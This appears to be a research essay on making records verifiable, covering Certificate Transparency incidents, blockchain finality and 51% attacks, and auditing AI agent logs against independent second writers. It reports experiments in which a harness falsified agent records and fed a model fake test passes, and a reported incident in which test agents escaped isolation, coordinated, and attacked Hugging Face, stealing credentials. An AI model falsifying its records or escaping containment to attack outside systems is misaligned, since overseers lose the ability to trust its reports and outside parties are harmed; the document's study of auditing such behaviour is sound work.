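On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015), published four days later, reported that Google found it in the public logs. It happened to be an Extended Validation certificate, which involves stricter identity checks. Chrome had required logging for that type since January, but not for others.

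Symantec attributed the certificate to internal testing and disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. According to Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and a few minutes of work. Symantec did another audit and announced 164 more certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

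Symantec also claimed that no test certificates had left its network. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* notes it is unclear how this could be true, since some were in public logs. The logs gave outsiders a way to challenge Symantec's account without access to its systems, though they didn't show that Symantec had meant to mislead anyone.

The logs were much less useful for catching the problem early. Mozilla traces the test certificates back to April 2009, and most certificates still didn't have to be logged in 2015. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. The 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains also had no domain owners who could notice them.

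Someone other than the domain's owner can sometimes spot a bad certificate. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs for certificates containing words such as "test" or "example" and found roughly 270 suspicious ones. Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean company that it allowed to issue certificates under its name.

By March the number had grown to at least 30,000, according to Google. But Mozilla counts only 127 confirmed cases, and 30,000 is roughly the total number of certificates that CrossCert and three similar partners had issued. The public logs showed that these certificates existed, but not whether the partners had checked the applicants properly. For that, investigators had to use the partners' own records, and CrossCert's records of its telephone checks were incomplete.

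Later that year, Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) scheduled Chrome to stop trusting almost all certificates from Symantec's old system by October 2018. The logs had supplied much of the evidence, but it mattered because browser makers could reject Symantec's certificates.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to public logs, where anyone could have found them.

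The first public warning in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare's security programme received reports of the problem on September 2 and on the morning of September 3, but staff mishandled both. Later that day, the team noticed a message on a public mailing list, and it declared an incident about an hour afterwards. Fina had by then revoked nine of the certificates, some within minutes of issuing them. It revoked the other three on September 4.

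Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs logs itself and offers its customers a monitoring service. It identified three failures of its own. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. Its filters weren't good enough to handle the large number of certificates issued for its own names. It also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains, because unfiltered alerts would have been too noisy.

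The certificates might easily never have been logged. Browsers require log receipts, but most programs that use lookup services such as 1.1.1.1 do not, and Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox, Apple devices and Android didn't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did. Fina told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the matching private keys, but Cloudflare could not confirm this, from the logs or otherwise.

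Logging requirements have since become stricter. DigiCert, another large authority, began logging all its public web certificates, including test certificates, on June 1, 2026, to comply with Chrome's rules for authorities. But Fina wasn't among Chrome's trusted authorities in 2025, so such a rule wouldn't have applied to it.

### When the logs failed

On June 30, 2021, a monitor computed the root for the first 65,569,149 entries in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, and found that it didn't match the signed tree head. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the mismatch to a single wrong bit in the hash of one entry, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

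DigiCert could not repair the log because it had already signed a root based on the wrong hash and had no practical way to construct a certificate matching that hash. Signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have looked like a split view. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. The case is good evidence that monitors can detect a tiny change in a huge log, although they can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was an accident or tampering.

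In 2020 DigiCert deactivated another log because attackers might have obtained its signing key. Chrome withdrew two more after database failures (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*). Another wrong bit ended a log in 2023, and unrecoverable errors ended one more (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

Receipt auditing has also proved useful in practice. In March 2025, two DigiCert logs had availability problems that lasted more than a week. Even after the logs seemed to respond normally, Chrome's audits kept finding many certificates that had valid receipts but were not yet in the logs. DeBlasio (2025), in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, gave this as the reason for withdrawing both.

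None of these cases involved a known attempt to hide a certificate. They show that outsiders can catch a faulty log, but they are weak evidence about how often anyone would catch a log operator colluding with an authority.

The failures caused little disruption because certificates carry receipts from more than one log. Chrome still counts older receipts from a withdrawn log toward the required number, as long as at least one other receipt comes from a log in good standing. An agent's operator could get similar protection by depositing each record's hash with two outside parties, so that the record would still have a witness if one of them failed.

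### Freezing entries while the log stays open

Certificate Transparency protects the entries in a log while the log is still open. Once an outsider has a tree head that covers a certificate, the operator can't remove that certificate without failing a later consistency check, even though new certificates arrive every minute. The same arrangement would suit agent records. The retailer could add the hash of each run's closing entry to a shared log that stays open for years. The record of the refund run would be fixed on day one, and the bank's rejections could go into a new entry on day two.

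Logs eventually close because operators limit each one to certificates that expire in a set period, which also keeps it to a manageable size. Wyvern2025h1, for example, was for certificates that expire in the first half of 2025. When a log fails early, Chrome sets a cutoff. For the two logs withdrawn in 2025, Chrome stopped accepting new receipts at 22:33:20 UTC on April 14.

A cutoff for receipts doesn't stop the log from growing. In January 2022, an old DigiCert log came back online after Chrome had announced the log's retirement and published a tree head with more entries, as Ayer reported in a reply to *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*. A final tree head would let readers recognise any later entries as additions, much as a closing entry does for an agent's log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie et al., 2021) includes a shutdown procedure that ends with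 a final tree head, but Treitz and Künnemann know of no software that has adopted this version of the standard.

### Knowing what should be there

Searching the logs takes considerable resources. Ayer's company keeps a 51-terabyte database of the logs' contents, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. Most domain owners therefore have to trust a monitoring service to tell them about every relevant certificate.

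Dahlberg and Pulls designed a way to reduce that trust. Their method sorts each batch of new certificates by domain name and builds an extra Merkle tree over the sorted list. The service sends the owner all the matching certificates, with proofs for the entries just before and after them. Because the list is sorted, the owner can see that the service hasn't left out a match. The same method could prove that a log of agent runs, sorted by run number, holds only one record of the refund run, but not that this record includes everything the agent did.

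A domain owner has its own list of the certificates it ordered and a strong interest in finding any others. With an agent, the operator is most likely to know what the record should contain, but the operator's conduct may be under review. The bank's list could reveal that refund requests are missing from the record, but not that a file deletion or a sent email is missing.

Agent records also lack a gatekeeper like the browser, which rejects certificates without receipts and so gives authorities a reason to log them. A bank can process a refund whether or not the harness recorded the request. Ayer could search certificates for suspicious words because they are public, but agent records often contain customers' private details. If an operator published only hashes of those records, outsiders couldn't search their contents.

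Outsiders can still check simple rules about when entries appear. Hof and Carle consider an attack in which a software archive sends one victim a malicious update and immediately releases a clean, newer version to everyone else. The log lists both versions, but the package's maintainer, who is most likely to notice the extra one, will keep quiet if they are part of the attack. Hof and Carle propose releasing updates on a fixed schedule so that anyone can spot an extra one. Similarly, an operator could number an agent's runs and commit to depositing a closing hash for each within a set time. An outsider could then see that the hash for run 112 was missing without knowing what the run involved.

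## What does blockchain finality guarantee, and what does it leave out?

An operator can deposit closing hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend together. The parties to a dispute then don't have to trust one organisation's log, but they rely on the blockchain's finality, the assurance that nobody will later remove or replace the entry. Some blockchains make a reversal improbable, some make it expensive, and some systems built on them accept a result if nobody disputes it for several days. Attackers, software faults and a community vote have tested these guarantees.

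### Blocks and reorganisations

A block contains a batch of transactions and the hash of the previous block, so a blockchain is a hash chain of blocks. Two participants may add different blocks after the same block, which splits the chain into branches. Each computer in the network, or node, then applies a rule to choose one branch.

Bitcoin's nodes choose the branch that took the most computing work to build. To produce a block, a miner tries one input after another until the block's hash falls below a set number. Producing a block therefore takes far more computation than checking one. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, Nakamoto described the chain as a record that nobody can change without redoing this work.

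If a heavier branch appears, the nodes discard the last blocks of the old branch and adopt the new ones, which is called a reorganisation. A transaction in a discarded block may reappear in a later block or disappear.

### The odds of a reversal

Suppose a customer pays a shop, collects the goods, and then tries to replace the branch containing the payment with another branch mined in secret. The shop can protect itself by waiting for several blocks before handing over the goods. Nakamoto calculated how much waiting helps. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power, *p* the honest miners' share, and *z* the number of blocks the shop waits for.

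1. While the honest miners produce *z* blocks, the attacker produces a random number *k*, with an average of *zq*/*p*.
2. If *k* is less than *z*, the attacker is *z* − *k* blocks behind and has a chance of (*q*/*p*)^(*z*−*k*) of ever catching up. Otherwise the attacker has already caught up.
3. Multiplying the probability of each *k* by the chance of catching up from there, and adding the results, gives the overall risk.

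Nakamoto calculated that with 10% of the computing power, the attacker succeeds about 0.02% of the time after a wait of six blocks, which takes about an hour in Bitcoin. The true figure is nearer 0.06%, because the calculation assumes that honest miners always take the average time to mine a block. The risk shrinks with every further block but never reaches zero.

The attacker's share of the computing power affects the risk much more than this correction does. If the attacker has 30%, the same six blocks leave a 13% risk. If the attacker has half or more, they will eventually catch up, however long the shop waits.

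### Twelve hours replaced for under $200,000

In 2020, attackers rented that much power to attack Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of the Ethereum blockchain. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* traces how someone withdrew about 807,000 coins from an exchange in late July and started mining a secret branch in which the coins went to the attacker's own wallets. On the public chain, the attacker sent the same coins back to the exchange, which credited the deposit. The attacker then had hours to sell the balance and withdraw the proceeds.

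After 12 hours the attacker published more than 3,500 secret blocks. They contained more work than the public branch, so most of the network adopted them, which erased the deposits. The coins were worth $5.6 million, and the computing power cost less than $200,000.

The same miner attacked again on August 6, replacing 4,236 blocks and making at least $1.68 million, according to Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August*. A third attack, on August 29, replaced more than 7,000 blocks, or about two days of mining, according to The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

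Bitquery could compare the two histories of the first attack only because a software bug prevented its nodes from accepting the reorganisation, so they kept the discarded blocks. The surviving chain was internally valid and contained no trace of the deposits.

A closing hash deposited during those 12 hours could also have disappeared from the chain or moved to a different block. Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic 51% Chain Attack July 31, 2020* found one large transfer in both branches, but 1,417 blocks later in the attacker's branch than in the other. A retailer whose hash disappeared could submit it again, though the new entry would prove only that the record existed by the later time. An auditor who had kept the old block could still show the original entry.

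Ethereum Classic's developers responded with a temporary rule that judges a competing branch partly by how long ago it split off. *ECIP 1100* (Isaac, 2020) proposed the rule to increase confidence in finality. In 2022, Ethereum, a separate blockchain, stopped using miners. This left Ethereum Classic with about 85% of the compatible computing power and was the main reason its risk of a reversal fell. *ECIP 1110* (Isaac, 2023) therefore proposed switching the rule off.

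### Making a reversal expensive

Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who deposit ether, the network's currency, as a stake and vote on blocks. Each block has a 12-second slot, and 32 slots make an epoch. The first block of each epoch is a checkpoint, as *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* explains. A checkpoint becomes final after two rounds of voting, each requiring votes that represent at least two-thirds of the stake.

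Two rounds take at least 12.8 minutes, and a transaction waits an average of 16 minutes for finality, according to Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality. The project aims to cut this wait in stages to about 10 seconds. The first stage, which separates votes on finality from votes on new blocks, is a candidate for an upgrade expected in 2027, but its design is unfinished.

The two-thirds rule sets the minimum cost of a reversal. To finalise two conflicting histories, attackers need votes from two-thirds of the stake for each. Two groups of that size must share at least one-third of the total stake, and every validator in both groups has signed contradictory votes. The network can detect this and destroy their stakes. Edgington puts the minimum loss at almost 13 million ether, which is more than $30 billion at $2,500 each. The penalty deters attackers, but it doesn't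 compensate anyone who relied on the reversed entry.

Many users don't wait 16 minutes. A newer rule can normally confirm in about 13 seconds that a block will stay, but it depends on a well-functioning network and lacks the financial penalty. To move its digital dollars between blockchains, the payments company Circle offers a standard transfer that waits for finality and a fast one that waits about 20 seconds. The fast transfer has a fee and a limit on the total amount in transit. An operator that has promised to deposit a hash within a minute could likewise report the quick confirmation first and check for finality later.

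### An hour without finality

On the evenings of May 11 and 12, 2023, Ethereum stopped finalising blocks. Some nodes had broadcast valid votes for old blocks, and checking those votes overloaded other nodes, including those running the Prysm software. On the second evening, participation fell to 30.7%, far below the two-thirds that finality requires. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developers, records a delay of four epochs on the first evening and nine epochs, or about an hour, on the second.

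The network kept adding blocks during both interruptions, though it missed many, and finality returned each time without intervention. Users noticed little of the incident, which delayed finality for new blocks, and the postmortem reports no reversal of a finalised block. A closing hash added to the chain at 17:25 on May 12 would have remained open to reversal for about an hour, so an auditor should check both when a hash appeared and when it became final.

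A different Prysm bug cut participation to 75% in December 2025, but finality continued because participation stayed above two-thirds. Afterwards, Offchain Labs estimated that a rival program, Lighthouse, might be running on more than 56% of the network. If a program ran on more than two-thirds, a bug in it could finalise an invalid chain without an attack. People would then have to choose between following the protocol's rules and following the chain the faulty software had finalised.

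### Final unless somebody objects

Optimistic rollups base finality on giving people time to object. They process transactions outside Ethereum to save money, then post the data and the claimed result on Ethereum. The operator puts up a deposit, or bond. Anyone can rerun the transactions and dispute the result during a challenge period, traditionally about seven days. Ethereum accepts the result if no dispute succeeds.

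*Optimistic Rollups* describes an efficient way to settle a dispute. The operator divides the disputed computation into two halves, and the challenger picks the half that contains the error. They repeat this until they disagree about only a single step, which Ethereum can check itself. If the operator's claim was false, it loses its bond, and part of the bond goes to the challenger. Either side also loses the dispute if it misses a deadline.

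*Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) notes that one honest validator is enough to catch a false result. But checking costs money and earns a reward only if there is an error to find. Landis (2023) modelled these incentives in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* and found that they don't match the behaviour the system relies on. A week without a challenge may therefore mean that the result was correct or that nobody checked it.

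The length of the challenge period is a compromise. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) points out that it must give honest challengers enough time to win, but every transaction has to wait at least that long for confirmation. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* explains that the seven days are mainly there to give people time to respond if a majority of Ethereum's validators blocks a challenge, rather than to allow for computation. Its tentative timetable allows one day to detect the attack, five to coordinate and install a new version of Ethereum that punishes the attackers, and one to complete the challenge.

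Some challenge windows are now shorter. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* accepts five days for rollups at an intermediate stage of development if they don't have to withstand a majority attack. The five days include one to outbid someone paying validators to exclude the challenge and four to recover from network failures. The rollup Base has adopted a five-day window, or one day if two different proof systems agree on the result, according to its *Faster Withdrawals*.

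### When a community undid a theft

L2BEAT assumes in its timetable that thousands of people can agree on a new version of Ethereum within days. One commenter on its post objects that this took nearly a month in 2016. That June, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and diverted millions of ether. The blockchain had worked correctly, but many users wanted to reverse the outcome.

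In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and left the choice to the community. A vote set the default in Geth, a widely used node program, but users could override it. The change took effect on July 20 and moved about 12 million ether to a program from which the fund's investors could withdraw their money. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners followed it.

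The opponents of reversing the theft kept the unchanged chain running as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before the split now had coins on both chains, as Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. Ethereum Classic also ended up with much less mining power, which made it vulnerable to the attacks of 2020.

Fortune (2016) called the event essentially a rewriting of the ledger, while Edgington writes that a social decision to rewrite history has never happened on Ethereum. According to *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the change transferred balances from a list of accounts to the recovery program without altering the protocol's rules. The blocks that recorded the theft stayed in the chain, so the change preserved record finality. It did not preserve outcome finality, because the attacker no longer had the money.

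Ethereum's current voting system, which didn't exist in 2016, makes an intervention harder. Node software won't automatically abandon a finalised block, so each node's operator would have to do it manually, according to another reply to L2BEAT. A large enough group could still agree to do so, but the risk to a refund log is remote because people are unlikely to split a currency over a retailer's closing hash.

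### What an anchored hash proves

Once a hash is final on a public blockchain, anyone with the matching record can show that this version of the record existed by the time of the block. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this proof works even if the parties never agreed on a trusted record-keeper, and that the hash survives if the operator goes out of business.

The operator still has to announce beforehand which blockchain account it uses. Otherwise the retailer could use one account to anchor a log with 40 requests and another to anchor a log with 37, and later produce whichever log suited it. Once the account is public, Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the first anchor for each batch as genuine and any conflicting later anchor as evidence of misconduct.

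Like any seal, an anchored hash can't show that the record is true or complete, although a missing batch would leave a gap in the sequence. The blockchain also doesn't store the record. If the retailer loses or deletes its only copy, the hash shows that a record existed, but nobody can recover the contents. Parties that expect a dispute therefore need to agree who will keep copies and who may read them.

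Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an anchor needs no challenge period, but they tested their low-cost anchor on a trial version of Base, a rollup that has one. A reader has to wait for that period to end if they rely only on Ethereum's acceptance of the result instead of rerunning Base's transactions. If a rollup posts its data in a temporary format called blobs, Ethereum's nodes may also delete that data after about 18 days, so an auditor who arrives a year later would need an archive that someone else had kept.

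Timestamping authorities offer a simpler service. The operator sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. The table compares this service with a transparency log and a public blockchain.

| Service | Whom the reader has to trust | What the parties must agree on first | What happens if the service closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority, for an accurate clock and a secure key | Which authority to use | The evidence survives if someone kept a copy |
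| Transparency log | The log's operator and the people who monitor it | Which log to use | The evidence survives if someone kept a copy |
| Public blockchain | The validators and the software they run | Nothing, though the operator must announce its account | The hash stays public as long as the network runs |

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already chosen an auditor. The retailer has already chosen one, and its dispute begins on day three, so it gains almost nothing from a blockchain's stronger guarantee against reversal. A public blockchain is more useful when agents from two companies cause harm together and neither company will accept evidence from a service the other chose.

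### A challenge period for agent records

None of these services checks the record's contents, so some designers want to give people time and money to check them. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that recorders could post bonds that anyone who proves fraud can claim. Other proposals from 2026 describe how such challenges might work.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme that lets a user claim a payout if an agent breaks one of its provider's promises. The user puts up a bond, which discourages baseless claims, and can submit the latest signed checkpoint from the session. The provider must then send the full transcript to an independent verifier, who compares it with the provider's earlier commitments and the user's checkpoint. The possible payout gives the provider a financial reason to keep the record accurate and available. But the scheme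 again depends on a trusted outsider, and a user could trick the agent into breaking a promise to collect the payout. The paper accepts that second risk because an agent should follow its policy even when users try to manipulate it.

The size of the bond determines who can afford to object. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) calculates how confident a challenger must be for a dispute to pay. If *b* is the operator's bond, *γ* is the challenger's bond as a fraction of it and *c* is the cost of the challenge, the minimum chance of winning is:

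minimum chance = (γ + c/b) ÷ (1 + γ)

If both sides put up $100 and gathering the evidence costs $20, the challenger needs a 60% chance of winning to break even. If the challenger's bond is only $20, a 33% chance is enough, but the operator will face more nuisance claims. A customer who is missing a $50 refund might not risk $100 even with a good case.

Privacy is another obstacle, since people can't challenge evidence they can't read. *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026) describes a protocol for confidential manufacturing bids that keeps the evidence private unless the other party raises a challenge. If the claimant fails to disclose it in time, the system marks the outcome as withheld. An agent's operator could keep customers' details out of public view in the same way, but would still have to answer challenges.

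Proof is harder to obtain than in a rollup, where anyone can rerun the transactions. *EigenAI* (2026) comes close to this for AI models by making their output exactly repeatable, so a committee can rerun a disputed request and compare every byte. A committee could check the refund agent's text this way, but it couldn't reproduce the bank's replies, and resending the requests might pay the customers twice. A challenger would need independent evidence, such as the bank's own list.

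In the refund case, few people have both the evidence and a reason to use it. The bank could count the requests, but it loses nothing if the retailer's log is wrong. The 37 customers who received their money have no reason to complain. The other three have a strong reason to object, but refunds can take 5 to 10 business days, so they might not notice a problem until after a five-day window had closed. The manager would have time to object to an accurate record, and also to change it if the retailer waited until the window ended to seal the log.

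The retailer should therefore seal and anchor the record immediately and apply any challenge period only to the result it claims, for example that all 40 customers got their money back. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* takes a similar approach, in which an agent can keep working while a claim about its side effects is open to dispute. If nobody objects during the period, the record should say that nobody objected by a given date and name the people the retailer notified. For refunds, the period should run for more than 10 business days from that notice, so that customers have time to find out if their money never arrived.

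## Can a sealed record be trusted if the audited party wrote it?

A seal can't show whether the refund log was true when the harness wrote it, so an auditor has to compare the log with a record the retailer didn't write, such as the bank's list of incoming requests. The bank is a second writer, which means it keeps its own record of the same actions and is outside the audited agent, harness and team. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a second writer exposes false records far more reliably than a seal or a careful reader does, although it can check only the actions it sees.

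### False records with valid seals

In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding harness, and then made the harness falsify its record while writing it. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because the harness hashed the false entries just as it would have hashed true ones.

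Records can also have gaps without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers ran SWE-agent as released, with GPT-5.5, and its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The records contained nothing false, but a reader could not tell from them that anything was missing.

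Only 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses in the study would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader with a single record can't tell whether it is one of the 33.

Few operators could offer an auditor more than a record written by their own software. Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model found none, although three frameworks kept an append-only log that they wrote themselves. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the other partial credit. Human reviewers didn't recheck these verdicts, and the search left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

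### How well readers spot an altered record

To test whether a careful reader would still notice that a record looks wrong, the researchers ran the five harnesses on 14 coding tasks and gave the records to three language models and a panel of people. They then altered one item in each of 115 records by removing it, changing it or inventing a new one. They refined the alterations until a strong model, shown the original and altered copies side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. The readers saw one copy at a time.

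| Reader | Correctly named the fault in the agent's task | Called altered copies altered | Called clean originals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at working out what had gone wrong in a task but much worse at judging whether the record was genuine. Gemini caught the most altered copies, but it also flagged so many clean ones that an auditor couldn't have relied on its warnings. Sonnet 5 did best overall but still missed about half of the alterations.

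Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked the models directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 faithful ones. Invented text was easier to detect, at least for Sonnet 5, which rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence.

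The models also overstated how much of their evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words. For every answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and label where each came from, and their labels put that share 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor therefore can't safely rely on a model to identify which parts of a record deserve trust.

### Comparing two records in both directions

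Dai and colleagues built a separate ledger into the sandbox, the closed environment where the agents ran, and the harness couldn't write to it. Any harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so the ledger logged every message between the harness and the model, every program that started, and every file that changed.

They then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

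1. For each item in the ledger, look for a match in the record. If there is none, the harness left something out.
2. For each item in the record, look for a match in the ledger. If there is none, someone invented or changed the entry.

In the refund case, the bank's list could serve as the ledger. If the retailer's log lacks three requests, an auditor can find them by checking each request on the bank's list against the log. To find a refund in the log that the agent never requested, the auditor has to check each log entry against the bank's list.

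A short program does the matching, so the result doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. Each harness stores its record in a different format, so the researchers wrote a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each. They also needed exemptions for text that a harness is allowed to add, such as an error message to the model.

The comparison caught all 28 of the falsehoods that aider had sealed. The table gives the results for records that the researchers altered afterwards.

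| Runs | When the researchers wrote the rules | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, five harnesses | While working with these records | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | Before, except for some exemptions | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with the later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
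| Two remaining harnesses, run later | Before the runs | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 result is the best evidence, because the researchers had committed to every rule and exemption before the records existed. The search for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15, but SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls in those. The program also flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with the ledger from a different run, so the rules weren't simply too lax to flag anything.

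They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. An auditor of the refund log would make the same mistake by accepting two entries for a request that the bank received once. The researchers changed the program so that each ledger item could match only one entry, and it caught all 50 attempts in a second round. The stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

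### When the harness also lies to the model

A ledger of messages doesn't help if the messages are false. In 14 further runs, the researchers had the harness change a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The false result appeared in both the record and the ledger, and a model given both treated it as true.

The other part of the ledger exposed the lie. It had stored the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to indicate whether it succeeded. The exit code contradicted the record in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and it raised no false alarm in 14 honest runs. Likewise, a log of the refund agent's conversation with the model can confirm that the model read "refund accepted", but only the bank can confirm that it accepted the refund.

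The ledger holds only the exit code of the last program in a run, not its text output, because a harness never sends that output back to the model. The comparison also does not cover the prompts that the harness writes. All the tasks involved code, and none lasted more than seven minutes, so agents that work for days or use many outside services could be harder to check.

### Why a sealed log cannot confirm some claims

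*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that, for some claims, no sound check can return "supported" from the audited party's own records, however well sealed they are. A sound check returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Otherwise it returns "undecidable". The proof assumes that the party may omit actions from its records but never invents any, and that second writers accurately record whatever passes through them.

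Suppose the retailer claims that a manager approved every refund the agent requested, and its log lists 40 approved requests.

1. In one possible history, the agent made those 40 requests and no others, so the claim is true.
2. In another, the agent also made a 41st request without approval and the harness left it out, so the claim is false.
3. The sealed log is the same in both histories, so a check that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both.
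4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable".

Giving an outsider the log's hash doesn't change this, because the hash is also the same in both histories. Seals and outside copies protect integrity, meaning nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. The claim about approvals also requires completeness, meaning no relevant entry is missing. The bank's list would settle whether there was a 41st request, because it would contain 40 requests in the first history and 41 in the second.

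### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

The same paper works through an invented case in which the mix of evidence is harder to judge. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The paper first makes this claim checkable by specifying the policy, the period, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment of every email with an attachment sent in March, before the agent sent it. An authorization server stores the approvals, and every external email must pass through a mail gateway.

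The agent's log lists three such emails. It has a hash chain and a signature, and both verify. The gateway's log lists four.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent with an approval | Matching approval | Delivered | Met the policy |
| 2 | Sent after a confirmation in the agent's chat window | No approval | Delivered | Broke the policy |
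| 3 | Sent, with no approval named | Log for that hour lost | Delivered | Undecidable |
| 4 | No entry | No approval | Delivered | Undecidable |

The confirmation for the second email doesn't count as approval, because the agent's own interface wrote it. If only the audited party records approvals, the argument about two histories applies again, because the party's records could be identical whether or not a person approved the email.

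The gateway shows only which account sent the fourth email, so the email doesn't prove that the agent's log is incomplete. The agent may have sent it through a route that it didn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could settle later cases like this by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

The second email alone refutes the firm's claim, because the claim covers every email. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to match every March email in the gateway's log to a valid approval and know that no email could bypass the gateway, since an email missing from the log might not have been approved.

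Refuting a claim can still require one complete record. The second email broke the policy because it had no approval, but the auditor can be sure of that only if the server's log is complete for that period. The server had lost its log for the third email, so that email might have been approved.

The manager's claim that the agent requested only 37 refunds is easy to refute in this way. It is false if the bank can produce 38 genuine requests from the agent.

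The proofs show that independent evidence is necessary, but not that any particular second writer is sufficient. The paper didn't test its method on real agents. Its assumption that the audited party never invents an entry can also fail, as it did in the aider experiment.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A real investigation ran into many of these problems. In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on a set of hacking tasks, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 agents instead communicated through an improvised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’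 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI's staff found the link on July 20, according to the company's technical report, when they discovered Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing records each had kept independently.

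Hugging Face's evidence was less complete than it first appeared. The July 16 disclosure referred to "the full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later company timeline of about 17,600 actions, apparently from the same log. According to the timeline, Hugging Face had recovered only some of the agents' logs, from an outside server that the agents had taken over. The company matched the recovered actions to logs from its own platform, which could confirm what the agents did inside Hugging Face but provided little evidence of what they did elsewhere.

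### What METR had to take from OpenAI

OpenAI operated the models and the test environment, so METR depended on it for most of the evidence. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with METR, and could redact the final report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions METR pointed out.
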